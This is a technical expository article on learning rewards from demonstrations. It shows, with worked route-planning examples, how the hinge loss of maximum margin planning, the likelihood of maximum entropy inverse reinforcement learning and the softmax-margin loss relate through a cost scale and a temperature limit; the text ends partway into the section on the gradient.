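# Softmax-margin and temperature limits: how hinge and log-likelihood objectives for reward learning are connected

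## Two objectives for learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. A taxi driver can demonstrate a good route across town but would struggle to say how many minutes of motorway driving a left turn is worth.

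Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the machine-learning form of the problem to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, and show that econometricians independently developed very similar mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application they know of is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), which fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

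More than one reward can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including that of the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes). Any method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Maximum margin planning, from 2006, searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than its alternatives by a clear margin. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from 2008, searches for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour probable. J. Andrew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote both original papers.

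### Markov decision processes and trajectories

Both methods model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. A finite time horizon, or a discount on later rewards, usually keeps that total finite. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the inverse problem, in which the reward is unknown and the learner has to infer it from data.

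In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built such a process from the roads around Pittsburgh. Its states are more than 300,000 road segments, and its actions are 900,000 transitions at intersections. The destination is a state where the trip ends and no more cost accrues. Transitions are deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. The starting point and the driver's choices therefore determine the complete sequence of states and actions, called a trajectory and written y.

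Features are measurements that describe a step of the trajectory, such as the type of road, its speed limit or the kind of turn. Adding them up along the trajectory gives a vector of feature counts, φ(y). For a Pittsburgh taxi trip this vector has 22 entries, for instance the miles driven on interstates and the number of hard left turns. A reward linear in the features has one weight for each of them, and the total reward of a trajectory is then

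w·φ(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + …

This total is the trajectory's score. Learning the reward now means finding the weights w.

An alternative to learning a reward is to predict each action directly from the features nearby. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) tested this as a baseline for outdoor robot route planning in *Maximum Margin Planning*. Their classifier typically predicted the next step with 70 to 85 percent accuracy, but the paths it produced matched the demonstrations poorly. If errors were independent, a predictor that is right 85 percent of the time would get twenty steps in a row right only about 4 percent of the time. A series of locally plausible steps also may not reach the goal.

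The alternative is to treat the whole trajectory as a single output. This is called structured prediction, in which the learner picks one object from a very large set and the parts of the object constrain one another. Barnes and colleagues describe route finding as classification in which every valid route from origin to destination is its own class. A grid of 10 by 10 city blocks has about 185,000 shortest routes between opposite corners, and a grid of 20 by 20 has about 138 billion. An objective that compares the demonstrated route with all the others is therefore usable only if a planning algorithm can make the comparison without listing them.

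For example, in a town with three routes, A, B and C, the demonstrator takes A. Under the current weights, A scores 2, B scores 1.5 and C scores 0, so a planner that maximizes the score already picks A.

### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues require A to beat each alternative by a margin that depends on how bad the alternative is. They measure badness with a task cost ℓ(y, y'), a fixed non-negative number for producing y' when the demonstrator did y, with ℓ(y, y) = 0. For path planning, a natural choice is the number of states on the planned path that the demonstrator did not visit, though Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results from a smoothed version that also tolerates nearby paths. If B uses one road segment that is not on A, and C uses two, the task costs of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2.

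Much of the literature calls this quantity a "loss". We call it the "task cost" to distinguish it from the training loss, which, unlike the task cost, changes with the weights.

The requirement on the weights is

w·φ(y) ≥ w·φ(y') + ℓ(y, y')  for every trajectory y'.

The right side is the alternative's cost-augmented score, which is its score plus its task cost (much of the literature says "loss-augmented"). The more a route differs from the demonstration, the larger the margin by which it must lose. In the three-route town, A scores 2. It needs at least 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 to beat B by the required margin, so it falls short. Against C it needs at least 0 + 2 = 2, which it just reaches.

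Getting from this requirement to a loss function takes a few steps, which Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search* (2009), lay out most explicitly. (They work with travel costs to minimize, so their signs are the reverse of these.) There is one constraint for every trajectory, and so exponentially many. But if the demonstrated trajectory beats the alternative with the highest cost-augmented score, it beats them all. A single constraint does the same work:

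w·φ(y) ≥ max over y' of [w·φ(y') + ℓ(y, y')].

The margin is meaningful only if the objective also penalizes large weights. Doubling all the weights in the example gives scores of 4, 3 and 0. Every constraint now holds, but the ranking of the routes is unchanged and we have learned nothing new about the demonstrator. Maximum margin planning therefore looks for the weights with the smallest squared length, ‖w‖², that satisfy the constraints.

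There may be no such weights at all. The demonstrator may have made mistakes, or the features may leave out what the demonstrator cared about. So each demonstration yᵢ gets a slack variable ζᵢ ≥ 0, an amount by which it may fall short, and the objective includes a penalty for using it. With N demonstrations the problem becomes

minimize (1/N) Σᵢ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to w·φ(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over y' of [w·φ(y') + ℓ(yᵢ, y')] for every i.

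The number λ is the regularization strength. A larger λ puts more emphasis on small weights and less on meeting the margins.

At the solution no slack variable is larger than it has to be, because any excess would only add to the penalty. Each one equals the shortfall exactly. The shortfall cannot be negative either, since the maximum runs over all trajectories, the demonstrated one included, and that one contributes its own score with a task cost of zero. Substituting the shortfall for ζᵢ removes the constraints and leaves

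(1/N) Σᵢ { max over y' of [w·φ(y') + ℓ(yᵢ, y')] − w·φ(yᵢ) } + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The expression in braces is the structured hinge loss. With only two possible outputs and a suitable task cost, the problem reduces to the support vector machine, the standard large-margin classifier. In the three-route town, route B has the largest cost-augmented score, 2.5, so the hinge loss is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The 2006 paper allowed this loss to be squared, and its experiments used the squared version with a correction for path length. The unsquared loss is the one connected to the likelihood objective.

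Let ŷ be the trajectory that a planner would choose under w. It scores at least as high as the demonstration y, so its cost-augmented score exceeds the demonstration's score by at least ℓ(y, ŷ). The hinge loss is therefore at least ℓ(y, ŷ), the task cost of the plan. Minimizing the hinge loss lowers an upper bound on this cost, which is the error that matters to the designer. The cost is hard to minimize directly because it jumps whenever the planner switches from one route to another.

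### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart and colleagues start from a probability model of the demonstrator. A trajectory has a probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

P(y | w) = exp(w·φ(y)) / Z(w),  where Z(w) = Σ over y' of exp(w·φ(y')).

Dividing by the sum Z(w), called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Models of this form are called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is linear in the weights, apart from the normalizing term log Z(w). Two trajectories with the same score are equally likely, and a trajectory that scores one point higher than another is e (about 2.72) times as likely. In the example, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078.

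Ziebart and colleagues derive the exponential form by choosing, among all distributions that match the demonstrator's average feature counts, the one with the greatest entropy, which adds as few other assumptions as possible. Economists explain the same kind of formula differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them, but their choices look random to an observer who cannot see the shocks to their preferences.

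Gleave and Toyer prove that the model is exact when transitions are deterministic. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues offered an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that this approximation can fail, using an example in which a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a reward of −100 the other half. The approximate model treats the lucky outcome as one the agent could choose, and subtracts only log 2, about 0.69, from the agent's score for doing so. If later rewards are discounted enough, the model favours the shortcut. This problem does not arise in road networks, where transitions are deterministic.

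To learn the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign turns this into a loss to minimize, and for a single demonstration y

−log P(y | w) = log Z(w) − w·φ(y) = log Σ over y' of exp(w·φ(y')) − w·φ(y).

This is the negative log-likelihood, and log Z(w) is the log-partition function. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still writes the log-likelihood as the demonstrated score minus log Z(w). For the three routes, log(e² + e^1.5 + e⁰) is 2.555, and subtracting A's score of 2 gives a loss of 0.555.

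The derivation does not produce the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Ziebart and colleagues used a training algorithm that similarly restrains the weights, though in a different mathematical form. The log-likelihood objective also needs some restraint, because doubling the weights in the example lowers the negative log-likelihood from 0.555 to 0.327, and scaling them further brings it arbitrarily close to zero. A fair comparison adds the same penalty to both losses.

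### The two losses side by side

For one demonstration y, and without the penalty, the losses are

structured hinge loss = max over y' of [w·φ(y') + ℓ(y, y')] − w·φ(y)

negative log-likelihood = log Σ over y' of exp(w·φ(y')) − w·φ(y).

The hinge loss and the negative log-likelihood both subtract the score of the demonstrated trajectory from a summary of the scores of all trajectories. Both are convex in the reward weights w, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The hinge loss summarizes the scores with a maximum, while the negative log-likelihood uses the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. This logarithm is called a soft maximum because it is a smooth function that is never below the largest score and depends mostly on the largest scores. The hinge loss also includes the task cost, which the likelihood omits.

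| Route | Score | Task cost | Cost-augmented score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.574 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.348 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.078 |

The hinge loss (0.5) and the negative log-likelihood (0.555) are close only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If C's score drops from 0 to −1, the hinge loss stays at 0.5 because B still supplies the maximum, but the negative log-likelihood falls to 0.505 because every route contributes to the sum. If instead C's score stays at 0 and B's task cost increases from 1 to 2, the hinge loss rises to 1.5 and the negative log-likelihood doesn't change.

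The training updates differ in the same way. The hinge update compares the feature counts of the demonstrated route with those of one rival, here B. The likelihood update compares them with the average counts over all routes, weighted by each route's probability.

The two methods differ much less once training is over. A planner can't use the task cost on a new trip, because there is no demonstration to measure it from. With weights from maximum margin planning, the planner looks for the highest-scoring route. Under the maximum entropy model, the highest-scoring route is also the most probable one, so the same route-finding program can use either set of weights. However, the margin method does not give a probability for each route, which Ziebart and colleagues needed to guess a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

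The formulas for the two methods differ in only two places, and the differences are independent. One can include the task cost in the soft maximum or leave it out, and one can gradually sharpen the soft maximum until it is practically a maximum. Papers still tend to present the methods as alternatives with separate motivations. In its background material, *Learning from Failures* (2025), a paper on aligning language models, motivates one with an intuition about margins and the other with a principle of minimal assumptions. Barnes and colleagues sort methods by loss function and put these two under different headings.

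These two objectives may be two settings of a single objective. If so, a designer who chooses between them is choosing a degree of softness and a weight for the task cost, and could also choose something in between. But losses that lie on a continuous scale can still favour quite different rewards. The hardest test is a demonstrator whose choices no single set of weights can explain, which is also where Ziebart and colleagues thought the margin method was weakest.

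## Softmax-margin: adding the task cost inside the soft maximum

The softmax-margin loss combines the soft maximum of the likelihood method with the task cost of the margin method. One way to build it is to take the negative log-likelihood and add each trajectory's task cost to its score before taking the exponential:

softmax-margin loss = log Σ over y' of exp(w·φ(y') + ℓ(y, y')) − w·φ(y).

The logarithm is called the cost-augmented log-partition function. The other way is to replace the maximum over cost-augmented scores in the structured hinge loss with a soft maximum, which gives the same formula. In the three-route town the cost-augmented scores are 2, 2.5 and 2, so the loss is log(e² + e^2.5 + e²) − 2 = 1.294, compared with 0.5 for the hinge loss and 0.555 for the negative log-likelihood.

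Suppose there are only two routes. Let z be the demonstrated route's score minus the other route's score, and let m be the other route's task cost. The negative log-likelihood is then log(1 + exp(−z)), and the softmax-margin loss is log(1 + exp(m − z)). This is the same curve moved m points to the right, so training proceeds as if the demonstrated route scored m points less. With more than two routes, the softmax-margin loss adds each alternative's task cost to its score.

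The task cost does not depend on the weights, so the loss is still convex. The training update differs from the likelihood update only in that it averages the feature counts over the cost-augmented distribution, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(w·φ(y') + ℓ(y, y')). For routes A, B and C, the model's probabilities are 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, and the cost-augmented ones are 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274. Route C therefore has little effect on the likelihood update but gets more than a quarter of the weight in the softmax-margin average.

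A larger task cost makes the change larger. *Loss-sensitive Training of Probabilistic Conditional Random Fields* (Volkovs, Larochelle and Zemel, 2011) compares several training objectives on a toy case with five possible outputs, of which the third is correct. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, and their task costs are 5, 1, 0, 1 and 5. In the cost-augmented distribution, the first output's probability rises from 43 to 87 percent, while the second's falls from 26 to 1 percent. The last output has the lowest score, but its probability rises from 6 to 12 percent because its task cost is 5.

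### Origins in speech recognition

Speech recognition researchers arrived at this loss both by starting from the hinge loss and by starting from log-likelihood. A speech recognizer labels each short slice, or frame, of a recording, so the number of possible label sequences grows exponentially with the recording's length, much as the number of routes grows with the size of a town.

In *Large Margin Hidden Markov Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Sha and Saul (2006) required the correct sequence to outscore every other sequence by a margin of at least the number of frames mislabelled in that other sequence. To handle the exponentially many constraints, they replaced the maximum over incorrect sequences with a differentiable soft maximum that dynamic programming can compute efficiently.

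Sha and Saul's loss differs from the softmax-margin loss because its soft maximum leaves out the correct sequence and a slack variable stops it from going below zero. On the three routes, the sum runs over B and C only, which gives a shortfall of x = log(e^2.5 + e²) − 2 = 0.974 and a loss of max(0, x) = 0.974. Putting the demonstrated route back into the sum gives the softmax-margin loss, log(1 + e^x), which is 1.294 here. This loss keeps shrinking as the demonstrated route gets further ahead but never reaches zero, while Sha and Saul's is zero once the lead is large enough.

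Povey, Kanevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Boosted MMI for model and feature-space discriminative training*, started from the likelihood. MMI stands for maximum mutual information, which in speech recognition usually means maximizing the conditional likelihood of the correct transcript. In the denominator of that likelihood, they boosted the likelihoods of competing transcripts according to the number of phone (single speech sound) errors in each.

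Later the same year, Saon and Povey (2008) connected Sha and Saul's method to boosted MMI in *Penalty Function Maximization for Large Margin HMM Training*. They began with Sha and Saul's constraints but included the correct sequence in the sum. The logarithm of that sum is always larger than the correct sequence's score, so the max(0, ·) around the loss has no effect and can be removed. The resulting objective differs from boosted MMI only in how it counts errors and in an extra term for choosing the size of the margin.

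Gimpel and Smith (2010) named the loss in *Softmax-Margin CRFs* and formulated it for conditional random fields (CRFs) in general, which are log-linear models of a structured output given an input. They applied it to finding the names of people, places and organizations in news text, where it beat likelihood training by a small but statistically significant amount. The loss has also been used to train neural networks. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) includes it among its training objectives, and Zhang, Manohar and colleagues (2021) apply the boosted version to speech recognition in *On Lattice-Free Boosted MMI Training of HMM and CTC-Based Full-Context ASR Models*.

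Gimpel and Smith's formula can be applied to learning rewards, although none of this work was about that. The formula requires only a set of possible outputs, a score that is linear in the weights and a task cost, and demonstrated trajectories come with all three.

### What the loss bounds

Gimpel and Smith show that the softmax-margin loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a second term. To see this, split the exponential inside the sum and use the fact that exp(w·φ(y')) = Z(w) P(y' | w):

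Σ exp(w·φ(y') + ℓ(y, y')) = Σ exp(w·φ(y')) exp(ℓ(y, y'))

= Z(w) Σ P(y' | w) exp(ℓ(y, y'))

= Z(w) E[exp(ℓ(y, y'))].

The expectation E is over trajectories drawn from the ordinary model P. Taking logarithms and subtracting the demonstrated score gives

softmax-margin loss = [log Z(w) − w·φ(y)] + log E[exp(ℓ(y, y'))].

The bracketed term is the negative log-likelihood, which is 0.555 for the three routes. The average of exp(ℓ) is 0.574 × 1 + 0.348 × e + 0.078 × e², or about 2.095, and its logarithm is 0.739. The sum of the two terms is 1.294, as expected.

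The softmax-margin loss is never below the negative log-likelihood. Task costs are never negative, so exp(ℓ) and its average are both at least 1, and the second term is at least zero. The loss is also never below the hinge loss, because a soft maximum is never below the maximum of the same numbers.

The third bound concerns the expected task cost E[ℓ(y, y')], often called the risk. This is the average cost of the mistakes one would get by drawing trajectories from the model. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm is a concave function. So

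log E[exp(ℓ(y, y'))] ≥ E[log exp(ℓ(y, y'))] = E[ℓ(y, y')].

For the three routes, the left side is 0.739 and the right side is 0.348 × 1 + 0.078 × 2 = 0.504. The whole loss is at least as large as the negative log-likelihood plus the risk. Since the negative log-likelihood can't be negative, the loss is also at least as large as the risk alone.

Gimpel and Smith also try the second term, log E[exp(ℓ)], alone as a training objective and call it the Jensen risk bound. Training with it took about half as long as minimizing the risk directly. The risk gradient requires averages of feature counts multiplied by task costs, whereas the gradient of the Jensen risk bound is the average feature counts under the cost-augmented distribution minus those under the ordinary one. Neither the risk nor the Jensen risk bound is convex. Learning failed completely when they started either one from weights of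 zero, so they started from weights already trained by likelihood.

The table below gives all five objectives for two routes, with a task cost of 1 for the wrong one. Gimpel and Smith plotted these formulas in the slides for their conference talk.

| Lead of the demonstrated route (z) | Softmax-margin | Hinge | Negative log-likelihood | Jensen risk bound | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.049 | 3 | 2.127 | 0.922 | 0.881 |
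| 0 | 1.313 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.380 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

When the demonstrated route is far behind, the first three losses grow by about one point for every further point it falls behind. The Jensen risk bound and the risk never exceed 1, the cost of the mistake. *Modified MMI/MPE* (Heigold, Deselaers and colleagues, 2008) points out that a single observation cannot dominate the objective when the error measure is bounded. The softmax-margin loss bounds the risk but has no upper limit itself, so a single demonstration that no reasonable weights can explain can dominate it.

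The bound can also be very loose. Suppose the model gives the driver's route a probability of 0.999 and the only alternative 0.001, and the two routes differ by twenty road segments, for a task cost of 20. The risk is 0.02 and the negative log-likelihood is 0.001. The softmax-margin loss is 13.1, because the alternative's probability is multiplied by exp(20), which is about 485 million. The hinge loss is also 13.1, so the looseness doesn't come from the soft maximum. Minimizing either loss would still increase the margin, even though the model already gets this case right almost every time.

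The bounds guarantee that when the softmax-margin loss is low, the likelihood loss, the hinge loss and the risk are low too. But if the demonstrations are inconsistent and no weights make the softmax-margin loss small, the weights that minimize it need not be good for any of the other three.

### The derivative in the cost scale

How much the task cost matters depends on its units. Gimpel and Smith multiplied it by 1, 5, 10 or 20 and picked the multiplier that worked best on held-out data. Call this multiplier the cost scale κ:

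L(κ) = log Σ over y' of exp(w·φ(y') + κ ℓ(y, y')) − w·φ(y).

At κ = 0 this is the negative log-likelihood and at κ = 1 it is the softmax-margin loss. Differentiating with respect to κ, with the weights fixed, brings down a factor of ℓ from each exponential:

dL/dκ = Σ ℓ(y, y') exp(w·φ(y') + κ ℓ(y, y')) / Σ exp(w·φ(y') + κ ℓ(y, y')).

The right side is the expected task cost under the cost-augmented distribution for that κ. At κ = 0, this distribution is the ordinary model, so the derivative is the ordinary risk, which is 0.504 for the three routes. At κ = 1, the derivative is 0.452 × 1 + 0.274 × 2 = 1.000.

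McDermott, Watanabe and Nakamura (2009) derived this result for speech recognition in *Margin-Space Integration of MPE Loss via Differencing of MMI Functionals*. The expected number of phone errors was already an established objective in that field, called minimum phone error (MPE), and people had treated it as a competitor to MMI. They showed that MPE is the derivative of boosted MMI with respect to the size of the margin.

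When κ is small, the loss is approximately the negative log-likelihood plus κ times the risk. At κ = 0.1, this approximation gives 0.605 for the three routes, and the exact value is 0.607. Adding a small task cost to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore adds a small amount of risk minimization.

The slope is never negative, so a training algorithm free to choose κ by minimizing the loss would always choose the smallest value available. To prevent this, Saon and Povey added a term to their objective that rewards a larger margin. At the best κ, the marginal reward equals the slope, which is an expected number of errors. They could therefore set the reward by deciding what share of the frames in the cost-augmented distribution should be wrong, and they chose one half.

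McDermott and colleagues went on to integrate the slope. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the expected task cost accumulated between two cost scales is the difference between the losses at the two ends:

∫ from κ₁ to κ₂ of (expected task cost at κ) dκ = L(κ₂) − L(κ₁).

They also used a version divided by κ₂ − κ₁, which is the average expected cost over the interval. From 0 to 1, the difference is 1.294 − 0.555 = 0.739, which is again the Jensen risk bound. It averages expected task costs that rise from 0.504 to 1.000 as κ grows.

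As κ goes to −∞, trajectories with a positive task cost drop out of the sum. If the demonstrated trajectory is the only one with zero task cost, only its term remains and the loss goes to zero. The softmax-margin loss is then the integral of the expected task cost from κ = −∞ to 1. The negative log-likelihood is the same integral stopped at 0, although its value doesn't depend on which task cost one uses.

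Over a narrow interval around zero, the integrated form closely approximates the risk, and computing it takes only two runs of a program that already computes the boosted objective. McDermott (2012), in *An integrated framework for "margin" based sequential discriminative training over lattices*, suggests using this approximation to check that a separate implementation of the risk objective is correct.

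### Computing it

A planning algorithm can compute the cost-augmented log-partition function only if the task cost breaks down into the same pieces as the features. The number of road segments not on the demonstrated route breaks down this way, because each such segment adds one. So does the smoothed cost that Ratliff and colleagues preferred, which is a sum over the states along the path.

Gimpel and Smith treat the task cost as extra features with fixed weights. For routes, one extra feature with weight κ is enough. It equals 1 on every segment off the demonstrated route and 0 elsewhere, so it adds nothing to the demonstrated route's score and changes only the partition function. An existing program for the likelihood needs only a few more lines of code, and each run takes the same amount of computation.

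In route learning, however, softmax-margin can require more backward passes. The ordinary partition function depends on the start and the destination, so one backward pass from a destination can serve every trip that ends there. The extra feature depends on the demonstrated route, so two different routes to the same airport need separate passes, as they do in maximum margin planning.

Some natural costs can't be written as a sum over the segments of a route. One is the fraction of the planned route that lies off the demonstrated one, because each segment's contribution depends on the length of the whole route. Auli and Lopez (2011), in *Training a Log-Linear Parser with Loss Functions via Softmax-Margin*, dealt with a similar problem in parsing, where the usual measure of accuracy depends on the ratio of correct grammatical links to total links. The two counts add up across the parts of a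 sentence even though the ratio doesn't, so their algorithm keeps a separate copy of each partial parse for every pair of counts and computes the ratio at the end.

This took about 44 copies on average and 4,888 in the worst case, and made training roughly ten times slower. Auli and Lopez also tried a cost that adds up wrong and missing links. Accuracy was nearly as high, and training time did not change significantly. This suggests that a simple additive cost is a sensible first choice for routes.

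Volkovs and colleagues consider multiplying the score difference by the task cost instead of adding the two. Each alternative then contributes exp(ℓ(y, y') × (1 + w·φ(y') − w·φ(y))) to the sum. Route C, which scores two points below the demonstrated route and has a task cost of 2, contributes exp(−2), or 0.135, whereas in the softmax-margin loss it contributes as much as the demonstrated route. Multiplying may well be a better way to treat an alternative that has a high task cost and already scores far below the demonstration. But the task cost and the score difference are both sums over segments, and their product is not, so the standard algorithms generally no longer work.

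### Why it is not a likelihood

The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of a probability. If the softmax-margin loss were as well, exp(−loss) would be the probability of the demonstrated trajectory, and these probabilities would sum to one over all trajectories the demonstrator might have taken.

The values of exp(−loss) don't sum to 1 over the routes a driver could demonstrate. For example, suppose two routes have equal scores, and each has a task cost of 1 when the other is the demonstrated one. If the driver takes the first route, the loss adds 1 to the second route's score, so exp(−loss) is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269. By symmetry, the value is the same if the driver takes the second route, and the two values sum to about 0.538. Under the ordinary model, each route has probability 0.5, so the sum is 1.

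This happens because the normalizer depends on the observed route. Z(w) is the same whichever route the driver takes, but the costs in the cost-augmented sum can only increase the weights of the routes not taken. Each number is therefore at most the ordinary probability, and the total is less than one whenever a possible mistake has a positive cost.

Dividing the two numbers by a constant would not make them always sum to one, because their total depends on the weights. If the first route leads by two points, the numbers become 0.731 and 0.047, which sum to 0.778. Maximizing them is therefore not the same as fitting probabilities, and when the demonstrator is inconsistent, this difference can change which weights come out best.

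Gimpel and Smith nevertheless list a probabilistic interpretation among the advantages of softmax-margin. In their slides, they place softmax-margin in the minimum divergence framework, which generalizes maximum entropy. Among the distributions that match certain average feature counts, this framework finds the one closest to a reference distribution. The solution is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(w·φ(y')) and normalized. If the reference is proportional to exp(ℓ(y, y')), the solution is the cost-augmented distribution, and exp(−loss) is the probability it gives to the demonstrated trajectory.

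The interpretation holds for one demonstration at a time, but the reference distribution depends on what the demonstrator did. It puts the most weight on the trajectories furthest from the demonstration, so we can't write it down before seeing the demonstration, and we can't use it to forecast what a driver will do. Heigold and colleagues similarly describe the margin term as an extra prior that depends on the observation.

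After training, the task costs are dropped, and the learned weights can still be used in the ordinary model P(y | w), whose probabilities add up to one. Heigold and colleagues make the same point about their margin-based training, which leaves the probabilities used in recognition unchanged. A navigation program could still use such a model to guess a driver's destination partway through a trip. But the usual reason for trusting those probabilities no longer applies, because the weights were not trained to make the observed behaviour as probable as possible.

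Volkovs and colleagues use task costs while keeping a normalized model. They replace the single correct output with a target distribution proportional to exp(−ℓ(y, y')/T), where T controls its spread, and fit the ordinary model to that. With T = 1, the targets for routes A, B and C are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. As T goes to zero, all the weight returns to A and the objective becomes the likelihood again. Here the task cost gives near misses some of the target probability, whereas in softmax-margin it has the opposite effect and raises the scores of bad mistakes in the loss. In their experiments on ranking search results, this objective did better than the others they tried, including the softmax-margin loss.

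## Lowering the temperature until the soft maximum becomes a maximum

A parameter called the temperature, written ε, connects the softmax-margin loss to the structured hinge loss by turning the soft maximum into a maximum. The soft maximum of N scores s₁, …, s_N at temperature ε is

ε log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/ε).

The formulas so far all had ε = 1. With the temperature included, the loss for a demonstration y is

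L(ε, κ; w) = ε log Σ over y' of exp((w·φ(y') − w·φ(y) + κ ℓ(y, y'))/ε),

where the cost scale κ is 0 for the likelihood and 1 for the softmax-margin loss.

*A Primal-Dual Message-Passing Algorithm for Approximated Large Scale Structured Prediction* (Hazan and Urtasun, 2010) varied the temperature to treat likelihood and margin training as one problem. *Blending Learning and Inference in Structured Prediction* (Hazan, Schwing and colleagues, 2018) credits the idea to that paper and to one by Pletscher and colleagues from the same year. *Sequence Prediction with Neural Segmental Models* (Tang, 2017) traces the limit itself to Heigold and colleagues, who proved in 2008 that their margin-based version of the speech recognition likelihood converges to the hinge loss for any fixed weights.

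### How far the soft maximum is from the maximum

Let M be the largest of the N scores. Taking exp(M/ε) out of the sum gives

ε log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/ε) = M + ε log Σᵢ exp((sᵢ − M)/ε).

No score exceeds M, so every term in the sum on the right is at most 1, and the term for the best score is exactly 1. The sum therefore lies between 1 and N, and

M ≤ ε log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/ε) ≤ M + ε log N.

As ε goes to zero, the two ends meet. The same bound holds for every setting of the weights. (N counts the possible trajectories here, including the demonstrated one, and not the demonstrations.)

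The soft maximum reaches its upper bound, M + ε log N, only when all the scores are equal. If the best score leads all the others by at least Δ, the excess over M is at most ε(N − 1) exp(−Δ/ε), which vanishes much faster than ε log N once ε is well below Δ. But a city offers many routes that are almost as good as the best one, so Δ may be tiny, and then ε log N is the safer guide. For the 138 billion shortest routes across a grid of 20 by 20 blocks, log N is 25.6. A temperature of 0.1 guarantees only that the soft maximum is within 2.56 points of the maximum, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 points requires a temperature of about 0.004. Longer trips need lower temperatures for the same guarantee, since log N grows with the length of the trip.

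The slope of the soft maximum in ε is the entropy of a probability distribution over the trajectories, so it lies between 0 and log N. The soft maximum therefore never rises as the temperature falls, and lowering the temperature from ε₁ to ε₂ reduces it by at most (ε₁ − ε₂) log N. Pillutla, Roulet and colleagues (2019) state this bound in *A Smoother Way to Train Structured Prediction Models*.

### Why the task cost has to be inside

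In the three-route town, the demonstrated route A scores 2, B scores 1.5 and C scores 0. With task costs added, the scores become 2, 2.5 and 2.

| Temperature ε | Loss with task cost (κ = 1) | Loss without task cost (κ = 0) | Largest possible excess, ε log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.294 | 0.555 | 1.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.163 | 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.0007 | 0.110 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

As the temperature falls to zero, the loss tends to 0.5, which is the hinge loss, if the task cost is inside the soft maximum, and to 0 if it is not. The zero-temperature limit of the likelihood is therefore the hinge loss only if the soft maximum includes the task cost.

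As the temperature approaches zero, the likelihood loss tends to the largest score minus the demonstrated trajectory's score. Tang notes that this hinge loss with zero cost is also called the perceptron loss. It is 0 here because A already has the highest score. If the demonstrator had taken B, it would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The perceptron loss requires the demonstrated trajectory to score at least as high as every other trajectory, but it doesn't require a margin.

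Getting from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to the loss of maximum margin planning requires adding the task cost as well as lowering the temperature. The added task cost is easy to miss because several papers describe the temperature as the only difference between conditional random fields and large-margin training. Hazan and Urtasun put the random field at ε = 1 and the structured support vector machine at ε = 0, but their random field already has the task cost in the exponent, where they describe it as a prior distribution. Their loss at ε = 1 is therefore the softmax-margin loss.

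*Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) takes the zero-temperature limit of the likelihood without a task cost. Gradient descent on the limiting objective gives conditional herding, an algorithm that predicts by majority vote, as the voted perceptron does. A likelihood-trained model would instead use a single estimate of the weights.

Leaving out the task cost matters more when large weights are penalized. The perceptron loss is never negative, and all-zero weights make it zero because they give every trajectory the same score. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² for any positive λ makes the zero vector the only minimizer. Lowering the temperature of the likelihood with λ fixed therefore shrinks the learned reward towards zero everywhere, which is uninformative. The direction of the shrinking weights may still be informative, depending on how the temperature is balanced against regularization.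 When the loss includes the task cost, zero weights give a hinge loss equal to the largest task cost, so moving away from them can reduce the loss.

Demonstrations sometimes have hidden variables, such as the missing parts of a GPS trace. *Efficient Structured Prediction with Latent Variables for General Graphical Models* (2012) extends the temperature family to such cases, again with the task cost inside the soft maximum. *Marginal Structured SVM with Hidden Variables* (2014) gives the outputs and the hidden variables separate temperatures, so one can take a maximum over routes while averaging over the ways of filling the gaps. With hidden variables, the loss is generally no longer convex, because it subtracts a maximum, or a soft maximum, over the possible completions of the demonstration.

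### What happens to the gradient

For any positive temperature, the gradient of the loss is

Σ over y' of q(y') φ(y') − φ(y),  where q(y') is proportional to exp((w·φ(y') + κ ℓ(y, y'))/ε).

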